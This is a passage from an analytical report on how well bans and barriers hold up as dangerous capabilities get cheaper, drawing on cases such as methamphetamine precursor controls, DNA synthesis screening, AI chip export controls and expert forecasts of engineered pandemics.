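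The tag would also assess people continuously. If it made one decision per person per day, it would have to wrongly flag innocent people no more than about once in 3.65 million decisions to stay within 800,000 false alarms a year. More false alarms would be manageable if each led only to a question. If there were one false alarm per hundred people a day and each took ten minutes to resolve, about 2.7 million full-time officers could handle them all. That workforce is large but not impossible, so the harder constraint is the number of plotters the system misses.

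Bostrom also mentions narrower versions, such as tagging only people on a list of special concern, or barring people under weak suspicion from using certain equipment. These cost less and intrude on fewer people, but they work only if the authorities can identify the right people in advance.

### Abuse and permanence

Bostrom acknowledges that despotic governments could use such a system to protect themselves from rebellion, that a dominant ideology could impose itself on everyone, and that people who felt watched might become bland and conformist. He also warns that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. He does not say whether, overall, the benefits outweigh these dangers.

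He does argue against waiting for the threat to appear, since building the system would take many years and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. One option is to build it early and leave it mostly switched off. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too tempting for later rulers. He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can see the data, but is unsure how well that would work.

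AI could make such a regime much more durable. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do all human work could keep an institution stable for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Past regimes changed because rulers died, successors disagreed and officials refused orders. Digital systems can store an exact copy of their goals, correct copying errors and restore a damaged system from backups. They could also do the monitoring and policing without human recruits. The institution would still need enough economic and military power to defeat any rival.

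If they are right, falling costs would not end every ban. In the earlier model, a ban can last for ever if its breach rate keeps falling fast enough, and this is the most detailed account of how that could happen. But the same methods would preserve a foolish ban or a cruel government just as well. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes another route to permanence, in which the settlement of space gives defenders a lasting advantage and whoever holds power at the start keeps it.

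Governments can abuse monitoring powers without planning total surveillance. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but serious outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. A government in that situation would answer to fewer people for how it used its monitoring powers.

The economist Robin Hanson disputes the case for such powers in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He writes that he has seen no data series showing that individuals and small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, poison, germs or hacking. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also cites Anders Sandberg, who plotted a historical index of weapons' lethality and found that an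 AK-47 and a nuclear bomb are about equally lethal per dollar, with no strong trend in damage by small actors.

Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. An unlikely catastrophe that calls for more government is hard to weigh against one, such as permanent tyranny, that calls for less. He would rather improve how governance works in general, and thinks anyone looking for new benefits of strong government should look just as hard for new harms.

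His point about data is a good reason not to build the system now. It is weaker evidence about the future, because Bostrom worries about a sudden discovery, which no earlier trend would reveal. His point about symmetry seems stronger. The risk of catastrophe from too little control supports universal surveillance only if it exceeds the risk that surveillance creates, and nobody has good estimates of either.

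### Where detection gets cheaper faster

Detection is most clearly ahead of evasion for banned industrial gases, at least within range of monitoring stations. One network covers any number of factories, and illegal producers could hide the gas only by capturing it, which would add to the costs they are trying to cut. Detection could also get ahead for large AI training runs if governments set up ways to check them while the necessary chips are still scarce and concentrated. More efficient algorithms would weaken that advantage because violators would have less computing to hide.

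The shift from diffusion to centrifuges made uranium enrichment plants far harder to find, and better satellites and trade data have probably made up for only part of the loss. But there are few enough states that watching each one closely is affordable, so detection can remain useful without getting much cheaper.

Detecting a disease outbreak gets cheaper as sequencing does, but finding a small illicit laboratory does not, because its work resembles thousands of legitimate projects. It is harder to predict whether detection will keep up with cyberattacks. Defenders can use AI to automate their search for intruders and already own the systems they are searching, but attackers can use the same AI to change their methods.

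Detection lags furthest behind evasion for shop-bought drones and AI models that anyone can download. Millions of people own or use them lawfully, and little distinguishes a dangerous user until the attack begins. These are also the capabilities that the most people can already afford, so bans on them have the most people to restrain.

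## Barriers put back on purpose and what they achieved

When the authorities can't find violators cheaply, they can still try to make a capability expensive again. They can restrict an ingredient, license its buyers, or persuade manufacturers to build a check into a machine. Suppose that such a barrier multiplies the cost by B, while the underlying cost falls by a factor of F each year. The cost is back where it started after

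log B / log F

years. For a tenfold barrier and costs that halve every two years, this gives the delay of about six and a half years mentioned earlier. For AI the same barrier would last a little over four years at Zhu's estimate of the fall in prices (1.7-fold a year), but only about 11 months at Emberson and Roodman's (13-fold).

The formula assumes that nobody finds a way round the barrier. Drug enforcement provides some of the best evidence on how quickly people find one, because police buy illegal drugs and record their price and purity.

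### Drug ingredients

In mid-1995 the US government closed two suppliers that may have provided more than half of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine in the country. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the drug's price then tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell by half, admissions for treatment by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. The paper found no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

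The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had mostly recovered after 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the initial success to the ingredient trade being concentrated in a few companies, and think the recovery came from producers finding substitutes.

In the illustrative example, a permanent tripling of the cost would have delayed the thresholds by about three years. A four-month tripling barely delays them, although this one probably kept many people out of hospital while it lasted.

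About a decade later, American states began to limit sales of cold medicines that people could use to make methamphetamine. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, could compare states that had limits with states that did not yet. They estimate that the limits cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 per cent.

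The controls reduced the number of small domestic methamphetamine laboratories, their target, which also cause fires and poison their neighbours, but they did not reduce the supply of the drug or keep it expensive. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites government figures showing that American production fell by 56 per cent between 2010 and 2015, while Mexico became the main supplier. Between 2007 and 2015 the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66 and average purity rose from 56 to 92 per cent.

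Midgette and Reuter (2024) see this as a general problem with synthetic drugs, which are cheap and hard to detect and can be made from many alternative ingredients. They also complain that the US government makes little effort to collect market data, which makes later controls harder to evaluate than the one in 1995. The International Narcotics Control Board, by contrast, considers the point where chemicals leak from legal industry into the drug trade one of the most valuable places to intervene, according to *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, a study of the Czech Republic.

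Restricting an ingredient could work better or worse against weapons than against drugs. A drug trade has many producers who sell every week, so they have strong reasons to find a substitute and can learn from one another. A lone plotter has no such network, and an 18-month interruption might end the plan. But a plotter may need the ingredient only once, so leftover stock or one careless seller could be enough.

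### Explosives ingredients

The European Union restricts several chemicals that people could use to make explosives at home. Since 2014, members of the public have not been able to buy these chemicals above a set strength unless their country licenses buyers, and sellers have had to report suspicious purchases. A stricter regulation replaced the original in February 2021. It covers online marketplaces and gives sellers 24 hours to report suspicious purchases.

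The European Commission reviewed the first version before proposing the second. It found that the chemicals had become harder to get and that reporting had improved, but that countries applied the rules unevenly and determined people could still get them. Bombers used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017, while the first version was in force.

Those attacks show that the barrier failed to stop some attackers, but not how many other attacks it prevented. Nobody seems to have published an evaluation that compares places with and without the rules, as Dobkin and colleagues did for medicines. Such a comparison would be difficult because bombings are rare and abandoned plots leave no record. Reports from sellers may matter more than the restriction itself. In the basic model, they raise the share of attempts that the police stop, even if the ingredients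 cost the same as before.

The burden falls on thousands of shops and on gardeners, pool owners and hobbyists, who need a licence or a weaker product. A burden of that size can last if governments keep renewing the rules, but sometimes they don't. An American programme that required about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites to protect their stocks lapsed in July 2023, when Congress failed to extend it.

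### Banknotes

In the 1990s, colour copiers, scanners and inkjet printers let people counterfeit money without a printing press. According to the US Secret Service, digital printing accounted for under 1 per cent of counterfeit dollars in 1995 and about 60 per cent in 2013.

Central banks responded to counterfeiting with cheap computers and printers by redesigning their notes. A group of them also developed software that recognises a protected banknote and stops a computer or printer from reproducing it. They announced it in 2004 and offered it free to manufacturers, many of whom adopted it voluntarily. Colour copiers already had similar detection.

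The software didn't end digital counterfeiting, since the share of counterfeits printed digitally kept rising. It may have stopped many casual attempts, but the published figures can't confirm this because they don't include people who gave up. Counterfeits have still stayed rare. In 2013 American authorities recovered about $88 million in counterfeit currency, when some $1.2 trillion was in circulation. The European Central Bank reported about 18 counterfeits for every million genuine euro notes in 2024.

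Holograms, special paper, checks by shops and prison sentences all help limit counterfeiting, so it is impossible to say how much of the effect is due to the software. Some failure is also tolerable, because a few hundred thousand false notes a year cost shopkeepers money but don't threaten the currency.

Software that blocks the copying of banknotes barely inconveniences lawful users, because hardly anyone has a good reason to copy one. Banknotes are also unusually easy to recognise, because central banks can add marks for machines to detect and there are only a few hundred designs in the world. A similar check in a laboratory machine or an AI model would have to recognise dangerous requests that carry no such marks.

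### Screening orders for DNA

Most laboratories that need synthetic DNA order it from a company. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe this step as the main point for intercepting misuse, because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is.

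The second check depends on what the customer orders. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent standards agree on verifying every customer's identity. Customers who order a sequence of concern must also show that they are legitimate users with a legitimate purpose. Most customers therefore face little more than an identity check. In tests, screening tools have missed some sequences of concern, though updates can catch most of what earlier versions missed.

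Gene synthesis companies began screening orders in the late 2000s, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. The main trade body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has long estimated that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's capacity to make genes. Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 large suppliers commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Nobody seems to have measured the share of companies that screen.

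Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) describe the targets of their employer, the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent of suppliers to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the industry met both targets exactly, and dangerous orders went to suppliers at random, screening would stop about 72 per cent of them. That is well short of the 99.8 per cent that the illustrative example requires in year 20, though other safeguards would add protection.

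If buyers knew which suppliers didn't screen, they would send dangerous orders to those suppliers. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This uncertainty is a stronger deterrent if refused orders are reported to the police, because each attempt then carries a risk.

Voluntary screening gives an advantage to companies that don't do it. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, writes as a supplier that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, so a competitor that skips it may win the sale. He wants Congress to make screening compulsory. That would remove the advantage, but Mehta and Hopkins warn that it could also entrench large companies, which can afford compliance more easily. Free tools reduce this problem. *Closing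 the implementation gap* describes open-source screening software that any supplier can run, from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science.

### The rules on DNA in late 2026

American policy has changed several times in three years. A framework issued in 2024 required recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screen orders. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, its first stage was due in April 2025 and a stricter second stage in October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

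The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, and will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. Recipients of federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening tools that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report orders that raise concern and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher can lose all federal funding for up to five years for a violation, which can also count against the whole institution.

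Earlier rules relied on suppliers to certify themselves. NIST must now test them, but only if it has the money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("New US rules on synthetic DNA"; 王, 2026) relays a reaction from the journal *Science* by Drew Endy of Stanford University, who calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but notes that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the funds.

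The policy's main gap is that private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money can buy from anyone. An estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. One bill in each chamber of Congress would extend screening to the rest of the market, but neither had passed by mid-November. NTI hopes for a combined law early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Until a law passes, a future president could rewrite the policy as easily as this one did.

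Foreign suppliers that want American customers also have a reason to comply. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and think a rule covering the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. China has no national screening rule, but some large Chinese suppliers already belong to the industry consortium.

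In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with penalties of up to 5 per cent of annual worldwide revenue. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reported in mid-2026 that negotiations between the EU's institutions had not fully begun. Austria's upper house was still debating the proposal on 7 October, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

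Britain has had screening guidance since October 2024 but no legal duty to screen. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes the guidance as similar to the American version, with some additions, such as asking customers to update their details every 18 months. Ministers were considering legislation in August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*.

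### Machines on the laboratory bench

Screening by suppliers works because most synthetic DNA comes from them, but a benchtop synthesiser lets customers make DNA in their own laboratories. These machines are spreading. The Scientist's *DNA Script expands global access to on-demand DNA synthesis* announces deals to distribute one company's model in Latin America, South Korea and Japan. The company promotes it to researchers who want to avoid long delivery times from distant suppliers. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* argues that supplier screening is still useful but that responsibility for screening may have to extend beyond suppliers.

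The new American policy does for these machines roughly what central banks did for copiers. Any machine bought by a federally funded laboratory must refuse jobs that a verified screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for working offline. If this works, the check stays with the machine wherever it goes, and an update to the list of dangerous sequences can reach every connected machine.

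The rule covers only new purchases, however. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many machines already in use, which manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back but don't have to. If a tenth of the remaining old machines left service each year, about 35 per cent would still be in use after a decade. Gronvall adds that synthesis is only one way to modify DNA, and would like more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

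### Chips

The supply of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated than the ingredient trade was in 1995. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest features. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports to China of the best chips and the equipment to make them. Japan and the Netherlands added controls on equipment in 2023.

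Chinese developers provide some of the evidence that the controls slow them down. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year; Nvidia sells millions. Even if Chinese engineers can design a competitive chip, Chinese factories struggle to make enough of them without ASML's best machines.

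The case against the controls also starts with DeepSeek. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just within the first version of the American rules, and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the price of the chips. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in 2025, arguing that they had mainly strengthened Chinese competitors. Huang has a commercial interest in selling to China, but the controls did give Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own chips.

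Both cases can be right. Scarce chips limit how many large models a country can train and how many copies it can run, but they do much less to stop a company from reaching a fixed level of performance, since better algorithms reduce the computing power it needs. If algorithms cut that need to a third each year, roughly the rate that Gundlach and colleagues' prices suggest, a control that left a rival with a tenth of the computing power would delay it by about two years, and one that left it with half would delay it by less than eight months.

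The exporting government can also loosen its own controls. In April 2025 the United States blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, then allowed them again that summer. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. This fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' warning that exporters press for looser rules.

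### Restricted models and the open-weight lag

AI developers can turn away individual customers when a model is available only through the developer's own service. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak programme went further by initially excluding most of the public. No American law required either restriction. The Straits Times reports that an order Trump issued in June 2026 asks companies to give the government access to their models voluntarily, but does not require them to seek approval.

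These controls stop working for a given capability once an open-weight model matches it, so the time open-weight models take to catch up is the best available measure of how long the controls last. Epoch AI put this lag at about a year in 2024. In October 2025 it estimated an average of about three months, using an index of many benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months in December 2025.

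The lag fell from a year to a few months while the chip controls were in force, which is some evidence against their effectiveness. They may still have had an effect, because the lag might have been even shorter without them. These estimates are about a year old, and a single release can change the lag by months.

Training on benchmark questions may also make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. A general index may be a poor measure of the specific capability that worries a government. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so defenders inside those companies get more time than the public lag suggests.

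With the hypothetical defences described earlier, an estimated lag of three months would still leave 25 per cent of systems that update automatically unprotected, and 80 per cent of those whose users must install the update themselves. An estimated lag of eight months would reduce those figures to about 1 per cent and 26 per cent.

Restriction doesn't account for all of this time. Followers would need some months to catch up even if the leaders published everything except the model itself. But early restriction may add to the lag, because followers can't train on the outputs of a model they can't reach. Nobody has yet separated the two effects.

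Running an open-weight model takes little hardware. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a single high-end gaming card, which costs about $2,500, match the best models from six to twelve months earlier. Chip controls can't realistically cover these cards because they are in millions of homes.

### What makes a barrier last

The six barriers differ in how many sellers a government must deal with, what else a determined person could use, and whom the barrier inconveniences.

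| Barrier | Suppliers to control | Substitutes | Burden on lawful users | How long it has held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | A few large distributors | Other sources within months | Small | Price effect gone in 4 months, most others in 18 |
| Explosives ingredients in the EU | Thousands of shops | Some | Licences, weaker products | Since 2014, with known leaks |
| Banknote detection | Makers of printers, copiers and image software | Other equipment | Almost none | Since 2004, effect unmeasured |
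| DNA screening | A few large companies and many small ones | Benchtop machines, other laboratory methods | Some cost and delay | Mostly voluntary so far |
| Chip exports to China | A handful | Smuggled, older and Chinese chips | Lost sales, fewer chips for Chinese firms | Since 2022, partly relaxed in 2025 |
| Restricted AI models | A handful | Open-weight models | Refusals, exclusion of most users | A few months for each capability |

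A barrier's initial effect seems to be larger when there are few suppliers, as in 1995, when closing two companies tripled a price. Substitutes seem to determine how long the effect lasts. The burden on lawful users affects whether governments and companies keep a barrier in place, which helps explain why the least burdensome one has needed no law. Six cases can't establish these patterns firmly, especially as only the first has careful measurements of both the effect and the recovery.

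A barrier can work in two ways, which the formula at the start of this section doesn't distinguish. It can multiply the price of an input, in which case its effect shrinks as the price falls. It can also add a separate burden that doesn't shrink with the price, such as the risk of showing identification to a supplier that reports to the police. Suppose an input costs $1 million today and halves in price every two years, and evading the checks on it costs another $500,000. After 20 years the input costs about $1,000, but the total is still about $501,000. The total can't fall below $500,000 unless evasion gets cheaper too.

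Keeping evasion expensive takes continual work. Screening software needs new lists and tests, and central banks redesign their notes every decade or so. If falling prices lower the cost of evasion 1.7-fold a year, the authorities have to make evasion 1.7 times harder every year to keep that cost constant, which compounds to about 200 times harder over ten years.

Barriers are easiest to renew at points that people must pass repeatedly. Each new DNA order goes through the current version of the screening tool, and each new generation of chips needs new machines and spare parts from a few companies. A developer can improve a hosted model's safeguards overnight. Barriers are harder to renew for technology that people already have. A government can buy back an old synthesiser or wait for it to break, but a published AI model doesn't wear out, and no one can recall every copy. Its developer can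 restrict the next model and gain a few months again, but people can keep using the one they have already downloaded.

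## Forecasts and expert surveys

DNA screening and similar barriers are meant to prevent catastrophes that have hardly ever happened, so there are too few cases to measure how well the barriers work. Researchers have instead asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely a catastrophe is and how much a barrier would change that likelihood.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. About half of the roughly 170 participants were superforecasters, who had done very well in earlier tournaments on short-term questions. The rest were experts, mostly from universities, laboratories and think tanks.

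According to Clancy, participants first answered 59 questions alone, then discussed them within groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers. Next, each group of superforecasters joined a group of experts to argue and revise again. Finally, everyone could read the other groups' forecasts and revise once more. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so the institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for predicting other participants' answers.

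The table gives the median final forecasts that a pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years.

| Pathogen | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Genetically engineered | Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered | Experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

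After months of argument, the experts' forecast for an engineered pathogen by 2050 was still more than five times as high as the superforecasters'. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert also gave a higher chance of human extinction by 2100 from all dangers combined, at 6 per cent compared with the median superforecaster's 1 per cent.

Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity. About 42 per cent of all the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which focuses heavily on such risks, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts may therefore have been more worried than their colleagues from the start.

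The historical record provides a partial check on the forecasts for natural pathogens. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* estimates from past plagues that the chance of one this deadly by 2100 would be about 20 per cent, before allowing for better medicine. Both groups gave far lower forecasts, presumably because they expected better medicine to reduce the risk a lot. There is no such record for engineered pathogens.

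### The time of perils

Clancy wanted to know whether these forecasts imply a "time of perils", a period that begins when science lets small groups make far deadlier viruses than before, and the yearly risk jumps. He therefore converted the medians into average yearly risks. His results match a simple calculation. If P1 is the chance of the event by one date and P2 the chance by a date n years later, the average yearly risk in between is

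1 − ((1 − P2) / (1 − P1))^(1/n)

The experts put the cumulative probability at 1.22 per cent by 2030 and 8 per cent by 2050, which gives about 0.35 per cent a year between those dates.

| Pathogen | Group | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically engineered | Superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Genetically engineered | Experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
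| Not engineered | Experts | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

Both groups expected the yearly risk from engineered pathogens to rise after 2030, as it would in a time of perils. Clancy calls this weak evidence, because most of the changes are much smaller than the spread of opinion within each group.

The forecasts for the years after 2050 fit the argument about falling costs less well. If costs kept falling and nothing else changed, the yearly risk should keep growing. Instead, the experts' estimate drops to a seventh of its peak, and the two groups, far apart before 2050, end up with the same yearly risk. Forecasters may have expected defences to catch up. Those who had already said 8 per cent by 2050 may also have added a little for 2100 without working out the yearly risk this implied.

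### Opposite advice on science

Slowing science as a whole would be the broadest form of restraint, and Clancy uses the forecasts to ask whether it would be worth it. In his thought experiment, a parent knows that a "time of perils", during which everyone has an extra chance d of dying each year, will begin when their child is born. The parent can delay it by pausing science for one year.

Without the pause, the child spends one more year in danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. The benefit of that year of science goes to the grandchild, who is richer and lives longer. Clancy estimates that the extra income raises the value of a lifetime by 0.125 per cent and the extra years raise it by 0.261 per cent. The parent should therefore let science continue if

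2d < 0.125% + 0.261%

This holds when d is below about 0.2 per cent. His preferred full model lowers the threshold to 0.12 per cent.

The tournament forecasts imply a d of 0.002 per cent for the superforecasters and 0.04 per cent for the experts. These figures are lower than most of the yearly risks in the table because most people would survive most such pandemics. Even the experts' figure is only a third of the threshold, so both groups' forecasts favour faster science as long as civilisation survives.

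Extinction changes the answer, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, using the experts' figures, speeding up science is a mistake if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of humanity's present welfare. If the two groups differed only on extinction risk, the threshold using the superforecasters' figures would be about 14,000 years. Someone who thinks the future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which group's figures they used.

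Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. The institute has since compared the groups' accuracy on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they did about equally well overall, so their records on these questions give no reason to prefer either group.

### Whether safeguards offset AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change under various conditions.

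| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar answers to the questions about AI capabilities. GovAI's estimate for a lone attacker, described earlier, rose by a similar factor. But the two studies are not independent, since GovAI thanks the institute in its paper for helping to run a forecasting survey.

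By these estimates, the safeguards would undo almost 90 per cent of the increase in risk. In the basic model, that means stopping about 68 per cent of the epidemics that would otherwise happen, which is far short of near-total control. DNA screening would stop a similar share of dangerous orders, 72 per cent, if the industry met the targets described earlier. So the experts thought that ordinary barriers could nearly make up for a very large fall in the skill required.

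However, the estimate covers only one year and one step in capability, so it doesn't show whether the same safeguards would be enough if the number of capable actors kept growing. The safeguards in the question were also more complete than those in place in late 2026. The AI measures included a requirement to keep the best models' parameters private, and the screening rule applied to suppliers in all the major economies, but neither rule exists yet.

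The choice of experts may have raised the estimates. *There is minimal quality data on expert concern* dismisses an earlier survey on extinction from engineered pathogens because it was very small and its participants were students selected for their existing concern about existential risks. The institute's experts were better qualified (78 per cent had doctorates), but it found some of them through workshops on AI and biosecurity, which probably attract people who take the danger seriously.

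The experts also misjudged when AI would reach the named capabilities. Most expected it to match the top virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

By their own conditional estimates, experts should then have raised the yearly risk to about 1.5 per cent. But in another survey by the institute, begun after August 2025, forecasters put the chance of a similar outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 per cent, the same as the original baseline. The comparison is loose because the participants and the exact question differed. Still, it suggests that people may be less alarmed by a test result than they predicted, perhaps because they trust the test less by the time the result arrives.

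### Predicting the laboratory trial

That later survey accompanied Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of novices with and without AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of novices in each group would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
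|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists did worst, although they knew the work best. They may have forgotten how hard the work is to learn, but the groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

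Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on written tests and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. Both errors could come from assuming that doing well on tests and helping in the laboratory go together.

The trial changed opinions only slightly. Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told participants the results and asked again how likely they thought a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results started lower, at 0.18 per cent, and fell to 0.10 per cent.

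Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the results of a future trial would change their estimates. If 25 per cent of novices with AI succeeded, against 5 per cent without it, the median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7 per cent. If half succeeded, it would rise to 1.3 per cent. In the basic model, five times as many able actors would cause five times as many breaches, but in the first case these forecasters expected only a little over twice the risk.

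A simple explanation is that novices account for only part of the risk. If about a third of the baseline risk grows in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays constant, a fivefold rise in success would multiply the total risk by 2.3 and a tenfold rise would multiply it by four, both close to the forecasters' answers. The constant part would come from people who already have the skills and from laboratory accidents, which the question included.

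After seeing the results, forecasters expected 7 per cent of novices with AI to finish the tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. No one has repeated the trial yet, so these forecasts are untested.

### A bet on a million casualties

Rees made a much bolder forecast in 2002, when he bet on the website Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. His reasoning closely resembled the five steps. He wrote that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people, some of them "individual weirdos", would be able to cause a biological disaster, and that regulations would work no better than drug laws.

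The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, for $400 to charity. Rees (2021) recounts in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* that Pinker argued an extreme event that had never happened was unlikely to happen by a particular date. Pinker reasoned that few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a deadly pathogen. In the model's terms, he thought the number of able actors and their chance of trying were both small.

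Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought that the virus had jumped from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed to wait for better evidence.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if at least two of 11 public health agencies stated by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. They took this test from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). The answer was no, so Pinker won.

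The science writer Matt Ridley, who argues for the laboratory origin, thinks the wrong man won the bet. He points out that most of the agencies had taken no position, so the rule measured their willingness to take one rather than what had happened. Pinker told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60 per cent. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) explains that a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline, and accepts that winning it does not settle the science.

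Even a proven leak would have been poor evidence for Rees's reasoning, because an accident in a well-funded institute could happen without biotechnology becoming any cheaper. A clear win for Pinker would also have shown little about hostile individuals, because the bet covered only 18 years.

Covid's origin affects the baseline in the institute's surveys. If the virus came from a laboratory, there has been at least one human-caused epidemic of that size in the past 50 years, which suggests a yearly risk of around 2 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. But with only one event, the 95 per cent range runs from 0.05 to 11 per cent, so the baseline would be uncertain even if Covid's origin were known.

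### From decades to for ever

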